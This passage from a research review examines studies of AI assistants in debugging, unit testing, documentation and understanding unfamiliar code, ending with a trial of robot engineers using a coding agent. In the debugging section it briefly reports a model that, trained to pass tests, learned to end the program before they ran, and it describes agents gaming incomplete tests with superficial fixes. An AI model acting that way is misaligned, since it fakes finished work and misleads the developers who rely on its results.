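An early comparison also found worse debugging with AI. Liu, Tang and colleagues (*Which is a better programming assistant?*, 2023) gave students either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. ChatGPT users scored far higher on writing algorithms (38.7 against 5.0 out of 100) but lower on debugging (65.9 against 84.2).

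Only 13 people did the debugging tasks, seven of them with ChatGPT. One ChatGPT user gave up and scored zero. Without that person, the ChatGPT average would be about 78, and most of the gap would disappear. The zero should count because giving up is a failure to complete the task, but a result that depends so much on one person is weak evidence. In one of the two tasks, the recorded times suggest that nobody in either group fixed either of two division-by-zero faults within the hour, yet six of the seven people who attempted that task scored at least 90.

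*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) tested a more modest use of AI, rewriting the error message that appears when a program fails. The study randomly assigned 103 people to see Python's standard message, a short AI rewrite or a longer AI explanation. Each person had three attempts to repair one short program, and hidden tests checked the result.

| Message | Fixed by less skilled people | Fixed by more skilled people | Fixed by everyone |
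|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Short AI rewrite | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Longer AI explanation | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 | 24 of 33 (73%) |

Participants rated the short rewrites as clearer and less demanding, but Moraru and colleagues found no significant improvement in how often people fixed the fault. Combining the two kinds of AI message gives an odds ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.1, so the best guess is still that the messages help somewhat. The study also used a model that is small by current standards, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

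Much of the difference came from one program, where Python's own error message pointed to the wrong line. Three of the nine people who saw that message fixed the fault, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw an AI version. On the other three programs, the rates were 69% with Python's message and 75% with the AI version. AI may help most when the standard message is misleading, though nine people are too few to establish that.

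*Not the Silver Bullet* (Becker, 2024), a University College Dublin study unconnected with METR's trials, had 106 students repair six C programs. Students made repairs faster with GPT-4's error messages than with standard ones in only one of the six programs, and messages written by human experts worked better than either. The study measured speed rather than completion, but it suggests that a stronger model doesn't automatically produce more useful explanations.

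The way an assistant works with the developer can greatly affect how often bugs get fixed, even when the model stays the same. Chopra and colleagues at Microsoft built a debugging assistant called Robin. When Robin lacks the information to identify a bug, it prompts the developer to pause the program at a certain line and report a value, instead of immediately guessing at a fix. In the larger version of their experiment, each of 16 developers debugged one program with Robin and another with Copilot's ordinary chat. Both assistants ran on GPT-4. The developers fixed the bug in 14 of 16 attempts with Robin and in 4 of 16 with ordinary chat.

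That difference is too big to attribute to chance, but the experiment had only two debugging tasks and no group without AI. Microsoft was also testing its own product on its own staff. Still, the result suggests that some failures with older chat assistants came from guessing too early, a fault in the assistant's design as much as in the model.

### What a stronger model could change

GPT-4o mini was already a weak model in July 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far better. A stronger model might well solve Huang and colleagues' hardest task at the first attempt. It would probably also make fewer mistakes in Eiffel, a little-used language in which GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote code that didn't compile. The finding that people solved fewer tasks with AI could therefore easily reverse, and so could Stack Overflow's advantage over the ChatGPT of 2023.

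A better model alone is less likely to change how people check suggestions. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the Cursor agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real issues in projects they knew. The developers resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting those they abandoned for unrelated reasons. They resolved all 5 bugs that affected only a program's visual interface, but just 5 of the 13 other bugs. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied with the fix, and 6 of the 16 still needed further tests or setup.

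Developers who divided an issue into steps succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 38% for those who gave the agent the whole issue at once. Developers also did better when they wrote some of the code themselves (11 of 14 issues, compared with 5 of 15 when they didn't). These approaches weren't randomly assigned, and a developer who already understands an issue can divide it more easily. A better agent might make dividing issues unnecessary, but a wrong fix from any model can get through when developers don't review the individual changes, and they didn't review them after about a third of the responses that changed code.

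In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 students programming tasks with GPT-4o mini and deliberately put faults into its correct answers, such as starting a loop in a sorting program at the wrong position. The students knew that the code was likely to contain mistakes, and hidden tests showed them when it failed. Compared with the model's own failures, planted faults more often led students to edit the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. That is partly because the planted faults were small changes to working programs. When the model had misunderstood the task, students more often rewrote their request. The study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the faults without a failed test.

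Agents can also take over the loop of failed suggestions from the programmer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, programmers had to carry code and error messages between the chat window and AutoProof. An agent that can run the proof tool itself could make twenty failed attempts while the programmer does something else, and a reliable check would reject them all. If the check is an incomplete set of tests, however, more attempts give the agent more chances to find a superficial fix that passes. Biolo and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a model trained to make all the tests pass learned to end the program before the tests could run.

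## Testing: more tests, more defects found and more false alarms

If a set of tests misses a fault, a fix that leaves the fault in place will still pass. Writing good tests is hard, and unit testing had the lowest estimated completion rate of the six kinds of task at SAP. People write many more tests in the same time with AI. In the main experiment on the subject, they also found more defects, but the comparison group had done its testing more than ten years earlier.

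### Why counting tests isn't enough

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more and charges £4 on smaller ones. The programmer writes "more than 50" by mistake, so the code charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. Two unit tests, one checking that delivery is free on an £80 order and the other that it costs £4 on a £20 order, would both pass. Twenty more tests at £81, £82 and so on would also miss the mistake, but a single test at £50 would find it.

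Branch coverage is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests run. The delivery rule has two outcomes, free or £4, and the first two tests run both, so coverage is 100% even though they miss the fault. A test can also run code without checking what it returns. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run.

Counting the defects that the tests find is better. Researchers can seed defects by hand or use a tool that makes many small changes to the program, such as turning "more than" into "at least". The mutation score is the share of these changes that make at least one test fail.

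Higher coverage and larger test counts do not reliably show that tests find more defects. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and McMinn, 2015) reports two controlled experiments with 97 people on EvoSuite, a test generator that predates large language models. The tool raised coverage by as much as 300%, but participants did not find measurably more bugs. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent wrote an average of 58 tests and humans 752, yet their mutation scores were nearly the same (0.55 and 0.57).

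### An hour of testing with AI

Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, gave master's students 60 minutes to find as many defects as they could in a Java library for collections of data, such as lists. The library had about 2,800 lines of code, with 37 seeded defects and one that was unknown until the students' tests exposed it. The students could use any AI tool, and most chose ChatGPT or Copilot. They could read the library's documentation and run a compiled version, but they couldn't see its source code.

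The researchers ran each student's tests on 37 versions of the library, each with one seeded defect. If any test failed, the student had found that defect. They also ran the tests on a version with no seeded defects. A test that failed there was a false alarm, unless a manual check showed that it had found a real fault.

The comparison group was 48 students who had tested the same library without AI for an earlier study. The last four rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

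| Average per student | With AI (30 students) | Without AI (48 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Share of the 38 defects found | 17% | 10% |
| Tests written per defect found | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| False alarms per 100 tests | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| False alarms per defect found | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The task had no end point, so the share of defects found is the closest measure of completion. It rose from 10% to 17% with AI, a large relative gain, but the average student using AI still missed more than four fifths of the defects.

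Students with AI wrote 119% more tests but found only about 75% more defects, so the test count overstates the gain in productivity. The additional 32 tests found 2.8 more defects, or about one for every 11 tests. This doesn't show that the AI-assisted tests were worse, because people tend to find the easy defects first, and someone who wrote another 32 tests by hand would probably also find fewer defects per test.

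Precision hardly changed. A test written with AI was slightly less likely to be a false alarm, but there were so many more tests that the number of false alarms nearly doubled. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the student's tests create 51 minutes of wasted work instead of 27, but they also find 2.8 more real defects. Most teams would probably accept that tradeoff.

Ramler and colleagues attributed the additional false alarms to the number of tests and found no sign that AI itself was responsible. The results of the students who found the most defects make this less certain. The top ten with AI produced 78 false alarms in total, compared with 23 for the top ten without AI. The researchers don't report how many tests these students wrote, so the AI group's higher total could be due to more tests or less careful checking.

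Individual results varied widely. One student with AI found 22 defects and another found none. The student who wrote the most tests, 321, reached 65% coverage. Another wrote 31 tests and reached 0%, because they tested similar classes that come with Java instead of the ones in the experiment. Leaving out the student who found 22 defects lowers the group's average from 6.5 to 6.0, so the result doesn't depend on that one student.

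Randoop, a much older tool that generates tests at random without a language model, also did well on this library. In *Improving Unfamiliar Code with Unit-Tests* (Winkler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), it took two hours to set up and then produced 5,368 tests in two minutes, which found 9 defects. That is more than the average student with AI found in an hour, though it took about 600 tests per defect. Randoop can't read documentation, so it can't detect when a function behaves differently from how it is documented.

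### A comparison group from 2011

The difference in defects found is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). But the students were not randomly assigned to the groups, so something other than AI could have caused it.

The biggest problem is that the comparison group's data are old. The results were published in 2012, and *An empirical investigation of human-based and tool-supported testing strategies* (Schmidt, 2011), a thesis, had already described the experiment. Since then, code editors have improved and automated testing has become more common in teaching and at work. Most of the newer students also worked part-time in software or a related field. These differences would all make AI look more useful than it was.

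Ramler and colleagues note that professional developers who repeated the original experiment scored about as well as the students, so somewhat more experience probably wouldn't raise a group's score much. This doesn't account for differences in the editors and other tools the groups used.

Motivation could have had the opposite effect. The earlier students competed to find the most defects, while the later ones received extra course points. If the competition made them try harder, the comparison understates the benefit of AI.

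The later students could also withhold their results, and 3 of the 34 did. Students who did badly had more reason to withhold, which would inflate the AI group's average. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if all three had used AI and found nothing, the average would fall only from 6.5 to 5.9, still well above the 3.7 without AI. It could explain why so few students with AI found no defects. Only 1 of the 30 found none, compared with 7 of the 48 without AI (15%), but adding three more students who found none would make it 4 of 33 (12%).

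A smaller discrepancy is that the 2012 study counted 35 seeded defects, while the 2025 study counted 37 plus the newly discovered one. The earlier group's average is the same in both studies, so the AI group may have received credit for defects that nobody looked for in the earlier tests. If the two additional seeded defects were about as easy to find as the rest, they added only about 0.3 to the AI group's average.

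AI probably caused much of the improvement, but these problems make the size of its effect quite uncertain. The kind of program also matters. Lists and similar collections are standard textbook material, so the models were probably trained on thousands of examples of how they should behave, and a company's own billing rules would be a harder test.

### Other trials of AI-assisted testing

*How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman, 2025) also compared AI users with people from an earlier study. Twelve students used the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to test two short text-processing functions. They averaged 12.1 tests and a mutation score of 89%, compared with 9.2 tests and 79% for developers in the earlier study, who worked without AI. The difference is in the same direction as in Ramler and colleagues' study, but the comparison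 has the same weakness and far fewer people. Among the twelve students, whether the test ideas came from the student or from ChatGPT made no significant difference to the mutation score.

Heavy use of AI tools may not improve testing. Ardic and colleagues cite an experiment by Mezzaro and colleagues in which students who relied most on a GPT-based assistant wrote fewer effective tests. But those students chose how much to rely on it, and weaker students may have asked for more help.

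In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 18 students to use either a general AI assistant of their choice or TestCompass, an AI tutor that suggests what to test but doesn't write the tests. One student assigned to TestCompass used only a general assistant, so the researchers moved them to the other group, which slightly weakens the randomisation. The students tested a program that steers a Mars rover and another that keeps score in bowling.

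| | General assistant (10 students) | TestCompass (8 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Rover: tests written | 28.3 | 12.0 |
| Rover: mutation score | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Bowling: tests written | 27.6 | 17.9 |
| Bowling: mutation score | 91.5% | 80.8% |
| Bowling: share of tests with errors | 2.6% | 11.0% |

Students with a general assistant wrote far more tests, but their mutation scores did not differ significantly from the other students' on either program. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback alone can support effective testing. But an experiment with 18 people could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points, and students with the general assistant scored higher on both programs. They also spent about 30 minutes on the bowling program, compared with 42 for the others.

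Only half of them ran the rover tests or looked at the results even once, compared with seven of the eight TestCompass users. Skipping this step seems risky, since running a test is the easiest way to find out that it doesn't work.

In all three studies, people wrote more tests when an AI could write them, and the larger sets of tests caught more faults on average. None of the studies randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, so the evidence on defects found is much weaker than the evidence on the number of tests.

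Tests are also meant to help people fix bugs. In a crossover experiment, Deljouyi, Koohestani and colleagues (2024) had 32 people fix seeded bugs using automatically generated tests. Some tests came straight from EvoSuite, while in others a language model had added realistic data, clearer names and comments. People fixed more bugs with the improved tests (p = 0.024). They also took less time, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

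This is one of the few results in which AI affected completion more clearly than speed, though the effect was clear for only one of the two programs. The experiment compared two kinds of generated test, so it can't show whether AI-improved tests are better than tests written by a person.

### Tests that confirm the fault

The code for the faulty delivery rule doesn't include the shop's promise of free delivery at £50. An AI model given only that code may follow its "more than 50" condition and write a test that expects a £4 delivery charge on a £50 order. The test passes and coverage goes up. When somebody corrects the rule, the test fails and raises a false alarm about correct code.

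Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call these fault-enforcing tests and measured how often they occur. They took 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. The researchers ran every test on both the faulty code and the correct code:

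| Result | What the test did | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Failed on the faulty code, passed on the correct code | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passed on the faulty code, failed on the correct code | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passed on both | 41–70% |
| Invalid | Failed on both | 16–37% |

In each project, tests that treated the faulty behavior as correct were at least 3.5 times as common as tests that exposed the fault. The procedure made this likely because the model received the old code and the faulty new code but no separate description of what the program should do, and it revised each test up to six times to make it pass. Many real test generators work in a similar way and discard tests that still fail, so they would also discard the few that exposed the fault.

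These tests tend to stay in a project. When Charoosaei and colleagues tracked them through later code changes, 83–91% still confirmed their fault at the end. Almost all the rest stopped doing so only because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

Coverage does not reveal this problem, because a test that expects the faulty behaviour still runs the faulty line. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined about 101,000 tests from 11 models. Some coverage measures helped predict which model's tests would catch real bugs when the models worked from correct code, but coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug.

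A person could check every expected value and still miss faults. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017) asked 54 participants to decide whether generated tests described correct or faulty behaviour, and found that they didn't necessarily spot all the faults. Giving the model a plain-language description of the intended behaviour may help only slightly, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), and people still have to check the expected results.

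Newer models write much better tests than older ones. In *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2024), fewer than 1% of the failing generated tests had found a real bug, and the rest were false alarms. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker*, Leith (2026) took tests that had been added with a bug fix, undid the fix and checked whether the tests failed. Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for one project caught the restored bug 96.6% of the time. For human-written tests in two large projects, the rate was 97.7% in Django and 95.4% in pandas.

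Leith's result is encouraging for guarding against old bugs, but somebody had already found and fixed the fault in each case. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) has a similar limitation. AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs and existing human tests caught 5, with nearly equal coverage, but the AI had information about each bug that the people who wrote the older tests did not.

The students in Ramler and colleagues' study didn't have the source code, which partly protected them from writing tests that enforce existing faults. They and their AI tools had to work out the expected results mainly from the documentation, which described what the library should do. Developers who ask an agent to write tests for an existing project usually let it read the code, so the gain of 2.8 defects may not carry over to them.

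## Documentation, summaries and understanding existing code

Researchers can't check documentation by running it, as they can with a unit test. Developers can always hand in some text before the time is up, so we learn very little from the share who do. It matters more whether the text is accurate and covers what a reader needs, and whether that reader can then use or change the code. The SAP researchers labelled documentation and summary tasks as finished or unfinished without explaining how they decided.

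Developers usually ask questions about existing code because they want to change it. Researchers can check whether the change works, so the evidence on completion is best for these questions. In one such experiment, people finished more of their work with AI than with a search engine, with no clear difference in speed. The evidence on written documentation is much more limited.

### Rebuilding the code from its documentation

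*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) proposes a definition of finished documentation that a computer can check. A language model receives the documentation and the file with one function's code removed, and must write that function again. The documentation passes if the new version gets the same results as the original on the project's tests.

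One of their examples comes from a program that converts web pages to plain text. The developers had documented one function with the words "Soft breaks", which is accurate but doesn't give enough information to write the function. The model produced code that starts a new line immediately, while the real function changes two settings that other parts of the program use later.

The researchers tried this on 238 Python functions with GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. Documentation that the model wrote in a single attempt passed for 34% of the functions. Their tool, Documentary, compares the rebuilt code with the original and revises the documentation to cover the differences, up to five times by default. That raised the pass rate to 53%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the model rather than the documentation, because a small model can write incorrect code even from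 a good description.

Documentation can also pass while containing a false sentence. The paper presents as a success one docstring (a description placed at the top of a Python function) from code that controls which websites may exchange data with a program. The docstring states that if nobody has set a list of permitted sites, the list is empty, "allowing all origins". In this kind of code, an empty list normally means no outside site is allowed. The model could still rebuild the function, which only has to set an empty list, but a developer who believed the sentence would misjudge the program's security.

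The test also compares the documentation with the code, which may itself be wrong. If the documentation described the faulty rule that makes the shop charge for delivery on a £50 order, it would pass, but if it described what the shop promised, it would fail.

Eghbali and colleagues also tested whether Documentary's text helps people. Eleven participants each made six small changes to unfamiliar projects, three using the original documentation and three using Documentary's, with up to ten minutes per change. They rated Documentary's text as more helpful for understanding the code (3.8 against 2.6 out of 5), but the average total time was 6.48 minutes in both conditions. The researchers picked changes that existing tests could check but reported only ratings and times, so the results don't show whether better documentation led to more correct changes.

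### Documenting two functions with GPT-4

In late 2023, Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej (*Can Developers Prompt?*, 2024) had 20 professionals and 30 students each use AI to document two short Python functions from a research facility's control software. One function turns a list of true/false values into text, and the other converts a date to a standard format. Half of the participants typed their own requests to GPT-4, and the other half clicked a button that sent it a prepared prompt with three worked examples and a template.

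About half of the people who wrote their own requests had to try again, often because they had asked for an explanation and got several sentences of prose instead of a code comment. In the end, all 25 of them had a comment for both functions, so a simple completion rate would be 100%. The participants then rated the comments from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best score:

| Rating | First function, own prompt | First function, prepared prompt | Second function, own prompt | Second function, prepared prompt |
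|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 4.12 | 4.72 | 3.52 | 4.68 |
| Nothing unnecessary | 3.28 | 4.32 | 2.84 | 4.68 |
| Nothing missing | 4.64 | 4.36 | 3.92 | 4.16 |
| Useful to developers | 4.12 | 4.44 | 3.52 | 4.60 |
| Helps understanding | 4.52 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 4.60 |

The prepared prompt did best on readability and on leaving out unnecessary information, with significant differences for both functions. Among professionals, no difference was significant, but with ten people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference. Professionals also knew better what to ask for, using the word "docstring" in 9 of their 20 successful requests, compared with 3 of 30 for students. Including that word was often enough to get the right format.

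None of the ratings covered whether the comment was true. The sixth, which the table leaves out, was for grammar.

The experiment can't show that AI helps people complete documentation, because everyone used GPT-4. Each participant wrote a short description by hand before using the tool, but nobody rated these descriptions, so they can't serve as a comparison. A better experiment would randomly assign developers to write documentation with or without AI, then give the documentation to other developers and count how many could make a working change. Borg and colleagues did something similar with code.

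Kruse and colleagues tested participants' understanding with two true/false questions about each function, asked before they generated the comment and again after they read it. Correct answers rose from 141 to 169 out of 200. Some of that gain may come from seeing the same questions twice and having more time to think about the code.

People did worse on one question after reading the documentation. The question was whether the first function accepts an iterable, which is anything a program can go through item by item. Of the 50 people, 47 answered correctly before reading the comment and 41 did afterwards. The generated comments used less technical language and left out the word "iterable", which confused some people who had already understood the code.

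The people who wrote their own prompts also improved more, from 67 to 86 correct answers out of 100, compared with 74 to 83 for those with the prepared prompt, even though they had rated their comments as wordier and less readable. Because the two groups started from different scores, this is only a hint that a long explanation may teach the reader more even if it makes a poor code comment. Ratings of documentation may therefore be a poor substitute for testing what readers can do with it.

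### Explanations that are wrong or leave something out

Most research in this area relies on such ratings. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, reviewed 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 on using AI to help people understand code. Twenty-six collected opinions of the tool or its output, and eight measured how well people performed. One of the eight tested Themisto, a tool that drafts documentation for data scientists. According to the review, it made them more productive, although some of its explanations were vague or inaccurate.

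Several of the studies counted errors in the explanations. Sarsa and colleagues found that 90% of AI explanations covered every part of the code, but only 67% of the line-by-line explanations were correct. In a study by Balse and colleagues, half of the explanations of faulty programs contained at least one false statement, and a third missed at least one of the faults. CodeAid, an AI teaching assistant, explained code accurately 95% of the time. These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and current models should make far fewer mistakes.

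An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions that each came with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct. In most cases they also saw an AI-written comment explaining the assertion, and the researchers controlled how accurate and complete the comment was.

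One function takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. The correct assertion checks that every returned item is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. The incomplete comment describes the items as shared and sorted but doesn't mention that repeats are removed.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance level. They were equally confident about both. Comments didn't improve their accuracy overall, and even accurate comments made no significant difference. Participants took longer with an accurate comment (about 115 seconds) than with no comment (94 seconds).

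Incomplete comments seem to have been worse than none. Participants were right 54% of the time with an incomplete comment and 63% of the time with no comment, but they were significantly more confident with the incomplete one. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on confidence, because accuracy with incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037) but not significantly lower than with no comment.

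GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions and comments, but the result is still relevant to stronger models because the researchers chose the flaws deliberately and mainly measured how well readers noticed them. Newer models will write incomplete comments less often, but people may be no better at noticing the ones that remain. A developer who checks AI documentation only for false statements will miss what it leaves out.

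### Labels beside the code

AI explanations did help in another experiment, where people were trying to learn what some code did rather than find a mistake in it. *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of that name, which automatically places short labels next to code that Copilot suggests, and compares it with an ordinary chatbot in the code editor. Thirty-two programmers, mostly postgraduate students, did a five-minute image-editing task with each. In both conditions, Copilot supplied code and GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations.

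After each task, participants answered 20 yes/no questions about the unfamiliar command that Copilot had given them. They got 90.2% right with Ivie and 65.0% with the chatbot. They would get 50% right by guessing, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 80% of the answers with Ivie and 30% with the chatbot.

The chatbot could provide much the same information as Ivie. When Yan and colleagues checked recordings from 12 participants, the correct quiz answers exactly matched the chatbot's descriptions slightly more often than Ivie's (89% against 83%). But people had to ask the chatbot for an explanation and then find the relevant part in a longer reply, whereas Ivie's labels appeared automatically.

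This study compares two ways of presenting AI explanations, so it can't show whether either is better than reading the code without AI. The test also favoured Ivie, because the researchers had checked in advance that its explanations of these commands made sense. The evidence on task completion is weak. Four people ended a task with a program in an error state when they used the chatbot, and none did with Ivie. If the tools were equally good, all four errors would still occur with the same tool one time in eight by chance.

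### Changing unfamiliar code with an AI helper

Developers have the most to gain from explanations of code they have never seen. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), researchers planted changes in code, and participants found 88.5% of them in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

*Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI helper lets people finish more changes to unfamiliar code. The researchers' tool, GILT, worked inside the code editor and used GPT-3.5. A developer could select code and click for an explanation, or type a question about it. GILT had no separate code-writing feature, but its answers could include code.

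In a crossover design, 32 participants did one task with GILT and another with a search engine. The researchers sought participants who hadn't used the libraries before. One task was to alter a chart and the other a 3D scene, and each had four subtasks, such as making a model rabbit sit upright on a chair. The programs worked but had no comments. Participants had 20 minutes per task. A subtask counted only if the solution was correct, so the measure combines completion and correctness.

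Participants completed significantly more subtasks with GILT (p < 0.01). Nam and colleagues report a difference of 0.47 subtasks per person, but it may be larger. The figure comes from a quasi-Poisson model, a model for counts that normally uses a log scale. If 0.47 is on that scale, participants completed about 1.6 times as many subtasks with GILT (e^0.47 ≈ 1.6).

Participants completed 66 of 128 subtasks (52%) with GILT, according to the published counts. If we ignore the model's adjustments for experience, the completion rate with a search engine would be about 40% if GILT users completed 0.47 more subtasks, and about 32% if they completed 1.6 times as many. The gain would be substantial in either case.

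The time people took to complete a subtask hardly changed with GILT. The estimate is 9 seconds faster, with a 95% confidence interval from about two minutes faster to 1.75 minutes slower. Qiao and colleagues write in their review that GILT significantly reduced the time, but these results don't show that. Scores on a short quiz about the code didn't differ significantly either. One participant was surprised at how little of the program they had to read before they could start changing it.

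GILT seems to have increased completion without increasing speed. Suppose someone has 20 minutes and needs five for each subtask they complete. They might finish one subtask with a search engine, or two with GILT, before getting stuck for the rest of the time. Completion doubles, but the average time per completed subtask is still five minutes.

The time limit makes this result harder to interpret. People who got stuck using the search engine might have found the answer with more time, in which case GILT only helped them find it sooner. Even with GILT, participants ran out of time before starting 30 of the 128 subtasks.

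The researchers also excluded subtasks that people solved without consulting GILT or the search engine. This makes sense for measuring the effect of information, but it leaves out answers that people worked out from the code alone. If these successes were more common when people had only a search engine, excluding them would exaggerate GILT's advantage. Part of the benefit could also have come from having help inside the editor, whatever produced it.

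Nam and colleagues then analysed professionals and students separately. The gain was significant for professionals (0.57) but not for students (0.29). The difference between the two estimates is 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that professionals benefited more. The term "professionals" is also used loosely, since 13 of the 16 were researchers and only one was a software engineer.

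The requests people typed suggest why students might get less from such a tool. One chart subtask depended on the term "annular wedge", the library's name for a segment of a ring. The term appeared several times in the program they had been given. Some professionals used it in their requests, but no student did. Students completed 11 of 13 subtasks when their last step was to click for one of GILT's ready-made explanations, and 18 of 31 when it was to type a request. They may have used the buttons on easier subtasks, but their apparent difficulty in wording requests resembles a problem in Kruse and colleagues' experiment, where people who didn't know the word "docstring" got long paragraphs instead of a comment.

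## Robot programmers who finished fewer tasks with an agent

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) found that experienced engineers at a German robotics firm finished 4 of 21 tasks with a coding agent and 14 of 21 without one. The engineers already knew their kind of code well. In the GILT experiment, where AI helped people finish more changes, participants worked on code they had never seen.

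### Two working days at AKE Technologies

AKE Technologies builds automated production systems. Its engineers program robot arms in RAPID, a language ABB created for its own robots, and watch the arms move in a simulator called RobotStudio before installing anything at a customer's factory. Four engineers took part, each with at least seven years' experience with RobotStudio.

They worked on the test tasks for two full days, eight weeks apart. On the first day, two engineers had the agent in the morning and the other two had it in the afternoon. On the second day, they were to swap and do new versions of the same tasks, so that each person would do every kind of task once with the agent and once without it. One engineer missed the second day for personal reasons, which left 42 attempts.

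AKE's customers don't allow their code on outside servers, so the researchers used AKE's own server to run Anthropic's Claude Code agent with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent had no access to RobotStudio.

The head of the robot programming team took the six kinds of task from real projects and set the time limits. In the refactoring task, engineers copied existing routines, renamed things consistently and fitted the copies into the program. For documentation, they filled in AKE's template for describing a finished program. The debugging task had eight deliberately inserted defects, two in syntax and six in logic. In the stacking task, engineers had to make a robot stack batteries.

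Another task was to program the robot's movements, or trajectories, between every pair of given positions, in both directions. Each routine is simple, but n positions need n × (n − 1) of them, so five positions need 20 and ten need 90.

Reversing a robot's path may require changing the types of movement as well as the order of the destinations. Each RAPID instruction gives a destination and the type of movement used to reach it. Suppose the arm swings to a point above a part and then moves straight down to it. If a programmer reverses the order of the two destinations but keeps each one's type of movement, the arm will swing away from the part instead of lifting straight off it, and might hit something.

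### Completion by kind of task

The table is calculated from the published times. An unfinished attempt counts as the full time limit.

| Task | Time limit | Finished with agent | Finished without | Average with agent | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | 60 min | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 60 min | 33 min |
| Documentation | 30 min | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 30 min | 30 min |
| Debugging | 30 min | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 29 min | 20 min |
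| Path reversal | 30 min | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 30 min | 23 min |
| Trajectories | 45 min | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 30 min | 19 min |
| Stacking | 45 min | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 45 min | 45 min |
| All | | 4 of 21 | 14 of 21 | | |

Engineers finished 3 of 12 tasks with the agent on the first day and 9 of 12 without it. On the second day, they finished 1 of 9 with the agent and 5 of 9 without it.

The engineer's absence left the comparison slightly unbalanced, with fewer agent attempts at the first three tasks and more at the last three. Adjusting for this by giving all six tasks equal weight produces completion rates of 18% with the agent and 67% without it, almost the same as the pooled figures.

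A fairer comparison is between the same person's two attempts at the same kind of task, one with the agent and one without. The three engineers who came on both days provide 18 such pairs. They finished only the attempt without the agent in nine pairs, both attempts in three, neither in six, and only the attempt with the agent in none. Practice doesn't explain this, because in six of the nine pairs the engineer used the agent second, after already doing a similar task. The evidence is still limited because all the pairs come from three people.

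Nobody finished the documentation in 30 minutes, so that task can't show whether the agent affected completion. The time limits may also have lowered the agent's completion rate on the other tasks. Some of the 17 unfinished agent attempts would surely have succeeded with another hour, but the engineers would then have been much slower than by hand. The difference in speed was clearest in refactoring, where all three people with the agent used the full hour and the slowest person without it took 42 minutes.

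### How much of the work was right

A task counted as finished when the engineer reported being done. The team lead later checked the results in the simulator and rated how well they worked from 1 to 5, where 3 meant they met AKE's expectations. If a correct solution needs a rating of at least 3, or all eight defects fixed for debugging, engineers produced 4 correct solutions out of 21 with the agent and 11 out of 21 without it. All four correct solutions with the agent were trajectories, and one of them was by an engineer who had run out of time.

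In debugging, engineers with the agent left 15 of 24 seeded defects in the code, and engineers without it left 5 of 32. On the first day, three engineers reported that they had finished, but each had missed at least one logic error. On the second day, both engineers without the agent fixed every defect, while the one with it fixed the syntax errors but left all six logic errors.

The team lead also rated how well the code followed AKE's programming standards and how readable it was, and an automatic checker counted violations such as wrong names. These averages are recalculated from the individual ratings:

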